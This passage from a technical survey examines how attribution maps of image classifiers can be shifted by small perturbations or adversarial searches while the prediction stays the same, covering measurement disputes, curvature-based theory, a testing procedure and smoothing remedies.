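- Random noise moves every pixel value up or down by ε.
- The top-k attack lowers the share of attribution on the k pixels that ranked highest at first.
- The mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible.
- The targeted attack raises the share of attribution inside a region that the experimenter has chosen.

The three attacks follow the same procedure. A program computes how the measure being attacked changes with each pixel value, moves every value by 0.5 in the direction that strengthens the attack, and cuts off any change beyond ε. It repeats this 300 times and keeps the most successful image that still has the original label.

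The gradient of a ReLU network is constant within each linear piece, so its rate of change is zero and can't guide the search. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replaced each ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, while constructing the images. They then tested the finished images on the original network.

Random noise with ε = 8 reduced the average overlap in the top 1,000 pixels to less than 30% for each of the three methods. The top-k and mass-centre attacks lowered the overlap and the rank correlation much further, by similar amounts. The predicted label never changed, and the network's confidence did not change significantly. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack on every measure, including the shift of the centre of mass.

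The targeted attack has no average result because someone has to choose a region for each image. In one example, SqueezeNet correctly classified a photograph as a trailer truck. After a perturbation with ε = 8, all three methods highlighted a cloud above the truck.

Random noise affects the maps less than the figure suggests. In an appendix, Ghorbani and colleagues say that the noise did not substantially change the maps' overall shape, although small areas within them were sensitive. They also found that the shift in a map's centre of mass matched people's impression of how much the map had changed better than rank correlation or overlap did. The noise result is therefore a reason not to read meaning into individual pixels. The deliberate attacks are a more serious problem because they can move the highlighted region itself.

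Images from CIFAR-10, which have only 32 by 32 pixels, were less fragile. Ghorbani and colleagues take this as support for their view that fragility grows with the number of inputs. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of image size, because they also used a different network for these images and compared the top 100 pixels instead of the top 1,000. Two unrelated rankings of 1,024 pixels share about 10% of their top 100 by chance, compared with about 2% of the top 1,000 for an ImageNet photograph.

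The gradient map of the altered image correctly describes the network at that image. It differs from the original image's map because the network behaves differently at the two images. An unstable map is therefore a poor basis for a general claim, such as that the network recognises trucks by their wheels, even if every number on it is right. Ghorbani and colleagues do not conclude that attribution maps are meaningless or that the methods miscalculate.

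### Steering the map towards a chosen picture

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose almost the entire map. In their opening example, the map of the altered image reads "this explanation was manipulated". In the main experiment, they altered one photograph until its map resembled another photograph's, so that a picture of a dog had the map of a picture of a cat.

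Their program minimises the sum of two terms:

‖h(x′) − hₜ‖² + γ · ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

Here x′ is the altered image (not a baseline), h is its attribution map, hₜ is the target map, and g is the network's output for all classes. The first term brings the map closer to the target. The second, weighted by the constant γ, keeps the output close to its original value. Like Ghorbani's group, they replaced the ReLUs with softplus during the search and tested the results on the original network.

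They used VGG-16, a larger convolutional network than SqueezeNet, and 100 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs for each of six attribution methods, including integrated gradients but not DeepLIFT. For all six, the maps closely resembled their targets after a few thousand iterations. Every image kept its label, and the median change in the output was about 0.001. They got comparable results with three other convolutional networks and with CIFAR-10.

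This experiment controls the output much more strictly than one that fixes only the label, so checking the network's confidence would not expose the manipulation. It limits changes to the image less strictly, because the sum has no term for the size of the perturbation and the program only keeps pixel values within the valid range, without capping each pixel's change at ε. Dombrowski and colleagues compared the original and altered images afterwards, using three similarity measures and visual inspection, and judged them very similar.

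Kindermans and colleagues had also made a cat appear in the explanation of another image, but they had to change the network's biases to do so. Here the network stays the same, so an attacker needs to control only the image, but still needs the network's weights to compute the search direction.

Ghorbani's attacks moved DeepLIFT's maps on SqueezeNet. An attacker could probably also steer these maps towards a chosen picture, because DeepLIFT's Rescale rule often agrees with integrated gradients, but the VGG-16 experiment does not establish this.

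Sarpong and Commey generalise from both experiments, stating that, for typical images, the change in the map from a small perturbation "can be made arbitrarily large" while the prediction barely changes. This goes beyond the evidence, because the experiments measured particular networks and the theorem in the VGG-16 study gives an upper limit on the change, not a lower one. If a map's absolute values always add up to 1, the total change cannot exceed 2. Sarpong and Commey also include Grad-CAM, which neither study lists among its methods.

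### The objection to top-k overlap

Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, argue that part of the apparent fragility comes from how it is measured. If every highlighted pixel moves one place to the right, the map looks the same to a person, but the top-k overlap may drop close to zero.

They propose a more tolerant version called LENS (for "locality-sensitive"). A top pixel in one map counts as matched if any top pixel in the other map lies within w pixels of it, both horizontally and vertically. The window is 3 by 3 pixels when w = 1 and 7 by 7 when w = 3. Each pair of maps has two LENS scores, because the result depends on which map's top pixels the windows are centered on.

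On one photograph of a flower, the integrated gradients maps from before and after the top-k attack overlapped by 14%. Allowing a shift of one pixel, the two scores were 25% and 37%, and allowing two pixels, they were 40% and 62%. On MNIST and Fashion MNIST, which contain small images of digits and clothes, the overlap after the same attack was near 40%, but one of the scores allowing a one-pixel shift was above 90%.

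Kamath and colleagues also found a large difference for random noise on ImageNet photographs, using about 500 images and ResNet50, a common convolutional network. The overlap was 26% for integrated gradients and 29% for DeepLIFT. When matches within three pixels were counted, it rose to 71% and 76%.

They are right that exact overlap is too strict for someone who reads a map as a set of regions. But a more tolerant measure also gives higher scores to maps that have nothing in common. Suppose the top k of d pixels are scattered at random in both maps. A window of (2w + 1)² pixels around one top pixel then contains a top pixel of the other map with a probability of about

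1 − (1 − k/d)^((2w + 1)²)

The table applies this formula to the image sizes and values of k that Kamath and colleagues used.

| Images | Pixels | k | Exact overlap by chance | Within 1 pixel | Within 3 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Fashion MNIST | 784 | 100 | 13% | 71% | over 99% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 1,024 | 100 | 10% | 60% | 99% |
| Flower | 16,384 | 1,000 | 6% | 43% | 95% |
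| ImageNet | 51,529 | 1,000 | 2% | 16% | 62% |

On ImageNet, the 71% for integrated gradients and the exact overlap of 26% are therefore each only about a quarter of the way from their chance levels to a perfect match. These chance levels assume that the top pixels are scattered at random, but in real maps they form clusters. Clustering lowers the chance level if two maps highlight different places and raises it if both highlight the middle of the picture. A tester can measure the chance level directly by comparing the maps of different photographs.

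Kamath and colleagues also suggest choosing top pixels that are not close neighbours, so that they cover several parts of an object. This raised the score for integrated gradients on ImageNet to 84%. But the windows around more widely spaced pixels cover more of the image, so the score expected by chance also rises.

Their survey provides weaker support than its headline figure suggests. Participants saw two maps of a flower photograph, one from before a perturbation and one from after, and 70% of the answers were classed as agreeing with LENS. These included answers that the maps were the same, that they differed but both related to the image, and that the map from after the perturbation was preferable. A person can give either of the last two answers after noticing a large change.

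Most of the LENS scores come from images designed to lower the exact overlap. When Kamath and colleagues redesigned the attack to lower a LENS score instead, it lowered both measures less than the original attack had. The maps may be stable at that scale, or the search may have been poor at lowering LENS. Kamath and colleagues say that attacks on such measures may need fundamentally different ideas.

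In their tests on the flower photographs, random noise of up to 8 on the 0–255 scale left 82% of the top 1,000 pixels of the integrated gradients maps in place, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The overlap depends heavily on the data, so "under 30% overlap" is not a general property of the method.

The opposite problem is that overlap can fall below the chance level. For one image in *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019), an attack on an ordinarily trained network left two integrated gradients maps sharing only one of their top 1,000 pixels (0.1%), fewer than two unrelated maps would normally share. Kendall's correlation was still 0.26, so the attack had pushed particular pixels out of the top group but kept some of the order in the rest of the ranking.

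### Requiring similar outputs as well

Kiourti and colleagues object to the choice of images, not to the measure. They argue that two images should count as similar only if the network produces similar outputs for them. Otherwise, a weakness of the network may look like a flaw in the attribution method. They count an image as similar to the original if the logit of the predicted class differs by at most δ and the Euclidean distance between the images is at most ρ. Their measure, Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR), is the average distance between the original map and the maps of these similar images.

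A generative adversarial network produces the images. It learns to make images that a second network cannot tell apart from a given set, in this case about 1,500 copies of the photograph being tested. Training takes about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and three minutes for a chest X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels.

They compared eight attribution methods, including DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays. For each dataset, they trained one network properly and stopped training another after one or two passes through the data. On CIFAR-10, these networks were 83.9% and 56.9% accurate. Average sensitivity, which uses the mean distance between maps rather than the largest, ranked integrated gradients last for the well-trained network and fourth for the undertrained one. OSR ranked the methods in the same order for both networks.

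A consistent ranking is useful for choosing between methods, but consistency does not show that the ranking is correct. The method also departs from its own definition, because it does not keep the output close to the original. Kiourti and colleagues deliberately use a large δ, which is 5 in the examples they display. If the other logits stay the same, a drop of 5 in one logit divides the odds of that class by about 150. As printed, the training formula penalises a generated image until its logit has fallen by δ, which pushes the output away from the original.

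The principle is still sound, and tests that hold only the label fixed should use it. The maps from the VGG-16 experiment would still fail, because the output changed by only about 0.001, which is within any sensible limit. OSR is also an average, so it can be low even if a few very similar images have completely different maps.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

SqueezeNet and VGG-16 date from the mid-2010s. Many image classifiers since then have been vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information from them with attention layers. Their maps could in principle have been steadier.

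Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *eXIAA*, tested an attack on two networks trained on ImageNet, the vision transformer ViT-B16 and the convolutional network ResNet-18. The attack needs only the network's predictions and attribution maps, not its weights. It first finds the class with the second-highest score, for example "cat" for a photograph of a dog. It then takes the image that the network most confidently classifies as a cat and selects the colour values with the highest attributions in it. Finally, it blends those values into the same positions in the dog photograph with a small weight α.

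They measured the change in the map as the sum of the absolute differences between the two maps, divided by the total of the original map. Two maps with equal totals and no highlighted pixels in common would give 200%. The table shows the results for α = 0.06 when the attack blends in the top tenth of the positive attributions. DeepLIFT SHAP is the version of DeepLIFT that averages over several baselines.

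| Network | Method | Map change, attack | Map change, random noise | Mean change in confidence, attack | Mean change in confidence, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Integrated gradients | 57.5% | 54.2% | 2.3% | 0.9% |
| ResNet-18 | DeepLIFT SHAP | 52.8% | 49.9% | 2.3% | 0.9% |
| ViT-B16 | Integrated gradients | 62.4% | 25.1% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| ViT-B16 | DeepLIFT SHAP | 109.3% | 56.3% | 2.4% | 0.5% |

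On ResNet-18, the attack is hardly better than noise at changing the map, and with fewer blended values it is worse. Only the transformer's results clearly support Pesce and colleagues' claim that their method significantly outperforms noise. Integrated gradients maps changed much less under noise on the transformer than on ResNet-18, but they changed just as much under the attack. Testing with noise alone would therefore have made the transformer's maps look more stable than they are.

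DeepLIFT SHAP changed about twice as much on the transformer as on ResNet-18. One possible reason is that attention layers multiply activations together, and many DeepLIFT programs have no proper rule for that. The experiment doesn't separate this from other differences between the two networks.

The attack is less strict than Ghorbani's. At α = 0.06, it can change a colour value by up to 15 on the 0–255 scale. It also doesn't reject images whose label has changed, and relies instead on the average change in confidence being small.

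*Playing the network backward* (2026) reports a maximum sensitivity of 1.448 for the plain gradient and 1.203 for integrated gradients with 100 steps and a black baseline, about 17% lower. The intervals around the two values do not overlap. Integrated gradients also had a lower average sensitivity, by about 12%. These results agree with the SqueezeNet result that integrated gradients is somewhat steadier than the gradient, and suggest that the advantage is modest.

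That order may not hold for random noise. In the ResNet50 experiment by Kamath and colleagues, the plain gradient kept 38% of its top pixels, more than DeepLIFT or integrated gradients did. A claim that one method is steadier than another should therefore specify the perturbation.

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) tested ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 transformer and report that the stability of the maps is highly sensitive to training choices, such as the learning rate. Two networks with the same architecture can therefore give different results, so the network in use needs its own test, even if there is a published figure for its architecture. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) extends the attacks to CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and reports that an attacker can steer its explanation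 maps without changing its predictions.

### Running the test

Someone who has to produce or judge a map can test it as follows:

1. Fix the output, the baseline, the number of steps, the software and the way of combining colour channels. If the baseline is a blurred copy of the image, decide whether to recompute it for each altered image, and report the choice.
2. Compute the map of the unaltered image twice. If the method draws random baselines, the two maps will differ, and the test cannot detect changes smaller than this difference. Doubling the number of steps gives a similar check on numerical error.
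3. Choose perturbations that match the use. For a scanner or camera, these are noise, compression and slight shifts of the image. If someone could gain from a misleading map, include a deliberate search.
4. Set ε in the original pixel units, before preprocessing, and round the altered image to whole values so that it could exist as an ordinary file.
5. Discard every altered image whose label has changed, and report how many there were. Also record the change in the logit or probability that the map explains.
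6. Compute the top-k overlap, a version that tolerates small shifts, and the shift of the centre of mass. Give k and the image size.
7. Compute the same measures for pairs of unrelated photographs to find the chance level.
8. Repeat this for at least a hundred images, and report the median and the worst cases.

The count in step 5 can be large. Kiourti and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.04 to 1,000 copies of one CIFAR-10 image, and the model classified only about 25 of them correctly. The maps of those 25 are weak evidence of how the method behaves around that image.

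The results should be read together. Suppose random noise leaves an overlap of 28%, but the centre of mass moves by only two pixels and the tolerant overlap is far above its chance level. The highlighted region is then a stable feature of the map, but single pixels and fine outlines are too unstable to interpret. If the centre of mass also moves a long way, the region is unstable too, and a caption such as "the network looked at the wheel" is not justified.

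If a small change to the image noticeably changes the model's output, part of the change in the map may correctly reflect the new prediction. If the map changes while the output stays almost the same, the map depends on details of the image that hardly affect the prediction.

Stability under noise is enough for a researcher debugging their own network with their own photographs. An auditor needs stronger evidence when the images come from a company with an interest in the result, because the company could choose them by a deliberate search. If the auditor's own search fails to move the map, that is only weak evidence of safety, because the search may have used a poor starting point, too few iterations or a measure that is hard to optimise. The auditor should at least repeat the search from several random starting points and with a different measure.

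## Why the map moves while the prediction stays

The attributions of min(x₁, x₂) can jump near a tie even when the output stays exactly the same. The table compares two inputs that differ by 0.01 in each value. Both use a baseline of (0, 0).

| Input | Output | Integrated gradients | Rescale | RevealCancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.00, 1.01) | 1.00 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (1.01, 1.00) | 1.00 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |

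The integrated gradients attributions jump because the function has a kink along the line x₁ = x₂, where its gradient switches abruptly from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The paths from the baseline to (1.00, 1.01) and (1.01, 1.00) are never more than about 0.014 apart, but they lie on opposite sides of the kink, so the gradient is (1, 0) all along the first path and (0, 1) all along the second.

The jump is this large only because both paths run alongside the kink. If a path crosses a kink at an angle, a small change in the input only shifts the crossing point. With a baseline of (0, 0.2), for example, integrated gradients gives (1, 0) for the first input and about (0.96, 0.04) for the second. With a uniform baseline, all pixels are equal at the start of the path, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph are often nearly equal at the end. Near ties may therefore be common for neurons that compare neighbouring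 pixels.

Rescale jumps for a related reason. The network computes min as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), so the ReLU's input is 0 at the baseline, −0.01 at the first input and +0.01 at the second. Its multiplier is 0/(−0.01) = 0 at the first and 0.01/0.01 = 1 at the second. The ReLU's output changes by only 0.01, but the multiplier scales the contributions from x₁ and x₂ separately, and these are about +1 and −1. When the multiplier switches from 0 to 1, both contributions pass back to x₁ and x₂ at full size, even though their sum is close to 0.

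DeepLIFT uses the ordinary gradient for neurons very close to their baseline values, but that doesn't help here because a ReLU has no gradient at 0. The multiplier approaches 0 from one side and 1 from the other. Shrikumar and colleagues argue that DeepLIFT avoids sudden jumps because the difference from the baseline is continuous. This holds in their thresholding example, which has a single input, but a continuous difference doesn't guarantee that DeepLIFT divides credit continuously among several inputs.

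With a bias, the multiplier changes continuously instead of jumping. If the neuron computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.001), the multiplier is 0 until x₁ − x₂ reaches 0.001, then rises to 0.009/0.01 = 0.9 at (1.01, 1.00). In general, if a neuron's input at the baseline is a distance b from the corner of the ReLU, the multiplier changes by at most 1/b per unit of change in the neuron's input. Real networks have biases, so jumps should be rare, but the attributions can still change very steeply.

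RevealCancel gives steady attributions here because it divides separately by the positive and negative parts, each about 1 in size, whereas Rescale divides by their tiny sum. But this depends on the wiring. If the network includes the neuron described earlier, which passes x₁ − x₂ unchanged to the ReLU, RevealCancel's attributions also jump from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

### Curvature

A kink is an extreme case of curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes as the input moves. The Hessian matrix H collects this information for a smooth function. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the gradient for pixel i changes when pixel j changes. Ghorbani and colleagues base their explanation of fragility on the approximation

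∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ Hδ

where S is the class score and δ is a small perturbation. In a linear model H is zero, so the gradient map is the same for every image.

The change in the score is approximately ∇S(x) · δ, which depends on the gradient but not the Hessian. If δ is perpendicular to the gradient, the score stays the same to first order, but Hδ can still be large.

A smooth version of min makes this visible. Softplus, (1/β) · ln(1 + e^(βz)), approximates a ReLU more closely as β increases. If it replaces the ReLU in the network for min, the gradient at a tie is (½, ½) and the Hessian is

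(β/4) · [−1, 1; 1, −1]

The second input differs from the first by (0.01, −0.01), which is perpendicular to the gradient at the first input, (½, ½), so the score stays the same to first order. But the gradient changes by about (−0.005β, 0.005β), which is large when β is large. The table shows exact values for x₁.

| Nonlinearity | Gradient at (1.00, 1.01) | Gradient at (1.01, 1.00) | Integrated gradients at (1.00, 1.01) | Integrated gradients at (1.01, 1.00) |
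|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Softplus, β = 100 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Softplus, β = 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| ReLU | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With two inputs, only one direction leaves the score unchanged. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Keeping one score fixed to first order rules out one direction, and keeping 1,000 class scores fixed rules out at most 1,000. An attacker still has almost 150,000 independent directions to search for one that changes the map. This helps explain how the attack on VGG-16 could hold the whole output nearly constant.

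Ordinary training does little to prevent high curvature. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) point out that standard training objectives do not regularise the gradients with respect to the input. They also cite work showing that these gradients come to resemble white noise as networks get deeper.

### What averaging along the path changes

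Integrated gradients uses many gradients instead of one, so its sensitivity depends on the curvature along the whole path. Let g(α) and H(α) be the gradient and Hessian at position α on the line from the baseline x′ to the image x. If the image changes by δ, the point at position α moves by only αδ, because the baseline stays fixed. The gradient there changes by about αH(α)δ. Putting this into the formula for integrated gradients and dropping terms of second order gives

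ΔIGᵢ ≈ δᵢ · ∫₀¹ gᵢ(α) dα + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · Σⱼ [∫₀¹ α · Hᵢⱼ(α) dα] · δⱼ

The first term arises because pixel i has moved slightly closer to or farther from the baseline. The second arises because the gradients along the path have changed. It contains an average of the Hessian that gives more weight to points near the image than to points near the baseline.

Averaging dampens the effect in two ways. The factor α averages ½, so if the Hessian is constant along the path, the second term is half of what it would be for the gradient at the image. And if the curvature is positive on some parts of the path and negative on others, their contributions can cancel. In the smoothed min with β = 10, the gradient for x₁ changes by −0.05. For integrated gradients, the second term is −0.025 and the first is +0.005, which add up to the drop of 0.02 in the table.

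The damping is incomplete because the curvature along a path may not cancel out. In the smoothed min it has the same sign all along both paths, so at β = 1,000 integrated gradients moves almost as far as the gradient. An attacker can also choose δ based on the averaged Hessian instead of the Hessian at the image. Myana and colleagues also describe the averaging as incomplete. They tracked the output along paths for 100 ImageNet photographs and found a flat stretch, a rapid change and then a plateau. The gradient spikes were noisier on the flat stretch and the plateau, and integrated gradients includes these gradients even though the output barely changes there.

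Completeness does not prevent the map from changing either. The changes ΔIGᵢ over all pixels add up to ∇F(x) · δ, the first-order change in the output. If the output stays the same, the increases and decreases cancel, but attribution can still move from one part of the image to another.

### Why the number of pixels matters

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that a large number of inputs makes maps more fragile. They consider a model that computes a weighted sum of the pixels and passes it through a nonlinearity, S = g(w · x). The relative change in the gradient for pixel i is then

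(Hδ)ᵢ / (∇S)ᵢ = (w · δ) · g″(w · x) / g′(w · x)

If the perturbation δ moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, w · δ is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Data preprocessing and weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, keep the Euclidean lengths of x and w roughly fixed as the number of inputs d grows, but the sum of the absolute weights can still grow. For example, the sum is √d if w has length 1 and its weights are all equal in size.

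√d is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and about 388 for a photograph with 150,528 values. Even if each value changes by the same small ε, the effects can add up to a total about seven times larger in the photograph. If the signs of the changes are random, the effects mostly cancel, and the size of w · δ is typically only ε, whatever the number of pixels. This is consistent with deliberate attacks being far more effective than noise.

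The argument explains why many tiny changes can add up, but this model's map cannot be fragile in the sense of the SqueezeNet tests, because the perturbation scales the gradient at every pixel by the same factor. Dividing the map by its sum therefore restores the original, and top-k overlap stays at 100%. The perturbation also changes the score as fast as possible, whereas someone attacking the map wants to leave the prediction unchanged.

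A network with several hidden neurons removes both limitations. Its score is S = Σⱼ vⱼ · g(wⱼ · x), and its gradient is a mixture of the weight patterns wⱼ:

∇S = Σⱼ vⱼ · g′(wⱼ · x) · wⱼ

Changing the image can alter the proportions of the mixture and so move the highlighted region. Ghorbani and colleagues analyse the case in which all the patterns are at right angles to one another. The perturbation that changes the gradient most then follows a single pattern, whereas the one that changes the score most follows the whole mixture. If 100 patterns contribute equally to the mixture, the angle between these two directions is about 84 degrees. (The paper says the directions are not parallel unless g′ = g″, but by its own formulas they differ whenever more than one pattern contributes.)

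They also measured this angle for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using a network they had retrained with softplus so that second derivatives existed. They plot the angles as a histogram and describe the two directions as orthogonal, or at right angles. This explains how a perturbation can move the map without moving the prediction, but it is not surprising in a trained network. Each image has 3,072 values, and two random directions in that many dimensions usually lie within a degree or two of a right angle.

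### A bound from curvature

Dombrowski and colleagues use curvature to derive an upper limit on how far the map can move. They consider the surface formed, in the space of images, by all images that give the same output. The gradient is always perpendicular to this surface. If the surface bends sharply, a short step along it changes the gradient's direction a lot while the output stays the same.

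The more sharply a circle curves, the more its perpendicular turns over a step of the same length. A circle's curvature is 1 divided by its radius. A step of 0.1 along a circle of radius 1 turns the perpendicular by about 6 degrees, but the same step along a circle of radius 0.1 turns it by about 57 degrees.

For two images p and p₀ on the surface, the theorem states

‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ| · D ≤ β · C · D

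Here h is the gradient scaled to length 1, λ is the strongest curvature of the surface in the neighbourhood, and D is the length of the shortest route between the images along the surface. β is the softplus setting, and C is a constant that depends on the network's weights. The theorem has these assumptions:

- The network uses softplus, so its surface has no kinks.
- Both images give exactly the same output.
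- The part of the surface near the images is in one piece, so that a route along it connects them.
- The gradient never becomes shorter than some fixed positive length in that neighbourhood.

The last assumption connects fragility with saturation. The curvature of the surface is the Hessian divided by the length of the gradient, so the same change turns a short gradient further than a long one. If Hδ adds 0.01 at right angles to a gradient of length 1, the gradient turns by about 0.6 degrees, but a gradient of length 0.01 turns by 45 degrees. A network that is very confident about an image may therefore have an especially unstable gradient map. The same relationship reconciles this account with Ghorbani's, and Mehrpanah and colleagues note that the two measures of curvature are equivalent up to normalisation.

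The distance D also matters. If the surface winds between two images that look the same, the route along it can be much longer than the straight line between them, and the bound then allows a large change in the map.

A high bound does not mean that the map will move. Two gradients of length 1 can differ by at most 2, so any bound above 2 is uninformative. The constant C contains products of weight sizes over all the layers, which can easily push the bound above 2. For a ReLU network, β is infinite and the theorem gives no limit. The theorem also doesn't cover integrated gradients or DeepLIFT. Dombrowski and colleagues expect similar results for methods like DeepLIFT that pass contributions back through the layers, but leave the proof to future work.

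### When integrated gradients has a guarantee

A map is Lipschitz in the input if, for some constant K, the map never changes by more than K times the change in the image. Sarpong and Commey distinguish this from continuity, a weaker condition that rules out jumps but allows changes of any steepness.

Lundstrom and colleagues show that integrated gradients can fail to be Lipschitz when the network contains ReLUs or maximum operations. Their example is max(x₂ − x₁, x₁ − x₂), the absolute difference between two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0). At (1, 1.005) the attributions are −1 and 1.005, and at (1, 0.995) they are 1 and −0.995. (The paper prints the signs for x₁ the other way round.) The output is 0.005 at both points, which are only 0.01 apart, but the attribution of x₁ changes by 2. With x₁ fixed at 1, the change stays at 2 however close the points are, as long as they are on opposite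 sides of x₁ = x₂, so no Lipschitz constant is large enough. Each attribution is also about 200 times as large in magnitude as the output.

They also prove a guarantee for smooth functions. If the gradient for pixel i never exceeds M in size and the gradient as a whole is Lipschitz with constant L, the attribution of that pixel is Lipschitz with a constant of at most

M + ½ · r · L

where r is the range of values the pixel can take. The two parts correspond to the two terms of the first-order formula, and the ½ again comes from the average of α. For the smoothed min with inputs ranging from 0 to about 1, M is 1 and L is β/2. With β = 100, the constant is about 26, so the attribution of x₁ can change by at most 0.37 between the two near-tie inputs. It actually changes by 0.24. With β = 1,000 the limit is about 3.6, far more than the actual change of 0.86.

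*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) similarly finds that, in a model with one layer and a smooth nonlinearity, the stability of both integrated gradients and the plain gradient depends mainly on the curvature of the nonlinearity and the size of the weights.

The guarantee covers networks built entirely from smooth operations, such as tanh or swish, on a limited range of inputs. It can't be extended to ReLU networks by replacing ReLU with an ever sharper softplus. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that the smoothed network's attributions approach the original's, provided the path spends almost no time on kinks. But L grows with the sharpness β, so the guarantee weakens without limit. Smoothness also doesn't ensure stability in practice, since a smooth network can have a very large L.

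### Is the network or the method at fault?

Each gradient map correctly describes the network at its own image, so Ghorbani and colleagues regard the difference between the maps as "fundamentally due to the network itself being fragile". They illustrate this with an image near one of the many boundaries where the network switches from one nearly linear piece to another. A small step across the boundary turns the gradient from horizontal to vertical.

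For the plain gradient this is hard to dispute, because the gradient is a property of the function. The case is weaker for integrated gradients, which is meant to divide the output among the pixels. The function min is not fragile, since its output never changes by more than the larger of the changes to its inputs, and a network meant to find the smaller of two numbers should compute exactly this function. Yet its integrated gradients attributions can jump when the inputs change only slightly.

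Myana and colleagues treat a path method as dividing each small rise in output among the features according to a set of weights. When the image changes, they split the resulting change in the map into two parts, one from the output rising differently along the path and one from the weights changing. In the near tie, the output rises steadily from 0 to 1 along both paths, so the first part is exactly zero and the entire jump comes from the weights.

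The Shapley value avoids such a jump. It gives (0.5, 0.5) for both near-tie inputs. For the absolute difference, it gives (0, 0.005) at one input and (0.005, 0) at the other, where integrated gradients changed by 2. It is steadier because it uses outputs instead of gradients. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023), which analyzes methods that remove features, assumes that the network's output is Lipschitz and says this holds for most deep learning architectures. If the output changes by at most K times the change in the image, a Shapley value with a fixed baseline changes by at most 2K times the change in the image, because it averages differences between two outputs.

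This doesn't make the jump in integrated gradients an error. At (1.00, 1.01), lowering x₁ by 0.01 lowers the output, but lowering x₂ by 0.01 does not. At (1.01, 1.00), the reverse is true. Someone who wants to know which input limits the output needs an answer that switches at the tie, but someone who wants to know how much each input contributed probably doesn't. Myana and colleagues also regard changes in the weights as informative, because the weights distinguish one feature from another.

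The map's movement therefore depends on both the network, which determines where the gradient changes, and the attribution method, which determines how much of that change reaches the map. For deep networks and photographs, the relative size of the two effects has to be measured, because it can't be inferred from toy functions.

The user has the same problem whichever is responsible. Ghorbani and colleagues describe a clinician who looks at the map for a pathology image that a network has correctly classified as malignant. A second image looks identical and gets the same label, but its map highlights a different area. Each map accurately describes the network at its own image, but that doesn't help a clinician who uses the map to decide where to take a biopsy, because the decision is about the tissue, which is the same in both images.

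Both positions are therefore right, one about the network and the other about the use of the map. The cause matters mainly because it determines the remedy. If the cause is the network's curvature, somebody has to retrain or modify the network, but if it is the way the method divides credit, the person producing the map can change the method without changing the network.

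## Making the maps steadier

Anyone with a trained network can change the method that produces the map, and someone who trains the network can also try to make its gradients change more slowly. Certification picks out the pixels that provably keep their status when the image changes slightly, without changing the method or the network.

An attack designed for the old map may fail on the new one only because it has the wrong target, so a fair test of any remedy searches for a new attack against the new map. Several remedies smooth the network first, so their maps describe a slightly different function from the one that made the prediction.

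### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad, the method in the 2017 paper of that name, adds random noise to the image many times, computes a map for each noisy copy and averages the maps. If f is the network's output, the average of the gradients is the gradient of

f_s(x) = the average of f(x + noise)

where s is the standard deviation of the noise. Myana and colleagues point out that f_s is smooth even if f contains ReLUs, and that the limit on how fast its gradient can change falls as s grows. SmoothGrad therefore explains a smoothed stand-in for the network.

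If we add random noise to the inputs of the function min(x₁, x₂), the average gradient for x₁ is the probability that x₁ is the smaller input after the noise is added.

| Noise s | Gradient for x₁ at (1.00, 1.01) | At (1.01, 1.00) | At (0.8, 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

With s = 0.1, the jump at the near tie almost disappears, and x₁ still gets full credit where it is clearly smaller. With s = 1, the map is steadier still, but at (0.8, 1.2) it gives x₂ 39% of the gradient even though x₁ alone limits the output. In a photograph, strong noise likewise makes the map steadier but blurs real differences between pixels.

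The averaging also adds sampling error. With 50 noisy copies, the gradient near the tie has a standard error of about 0.07, which is larger than the true difference of 0.06 between the two inputs at s = 0.1. Halving the error takes four times as many copies. A comparison of two images' maps should use the same random noise for both, or it will partly measure the noise.

Averaging integrated gradients over 50 noisy copies with 50 steps each takes 2,500 gradients. Myana and colleagues kept the total at 200, comparing integrated gradients with 200 steps to an average over 10 noisy copies with 20 steps each. Averaging reduced the largest absolute change in the map on all six ImageNet networks, by factors of 1.6 to 3.5. But relative to the size of the map's values, the averaged maps were steadier on the three transformers and less steady on the other three networks. Averaging makes random positive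 and negative values cancel, which shrinks the values across the whole map and therefore the absolute changes too.

The same study ran SmoothGrad on its own, with 50 copies and 10% noise. Its maps overlapped more with object outlines than integrated gradients maps did on all six networks, but they did worse on all three tests that insert or remove the top-ranked pixels. Part of this gap may come from using plain gradients instead of gradients along a path, but the result fits the pattern that a map can look cleaner while predicting the network's reactions less well. The study did not test deliberate attacks on SmoothGrad, so its figures cover only random perturbations.

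### Explaining a softplus copy

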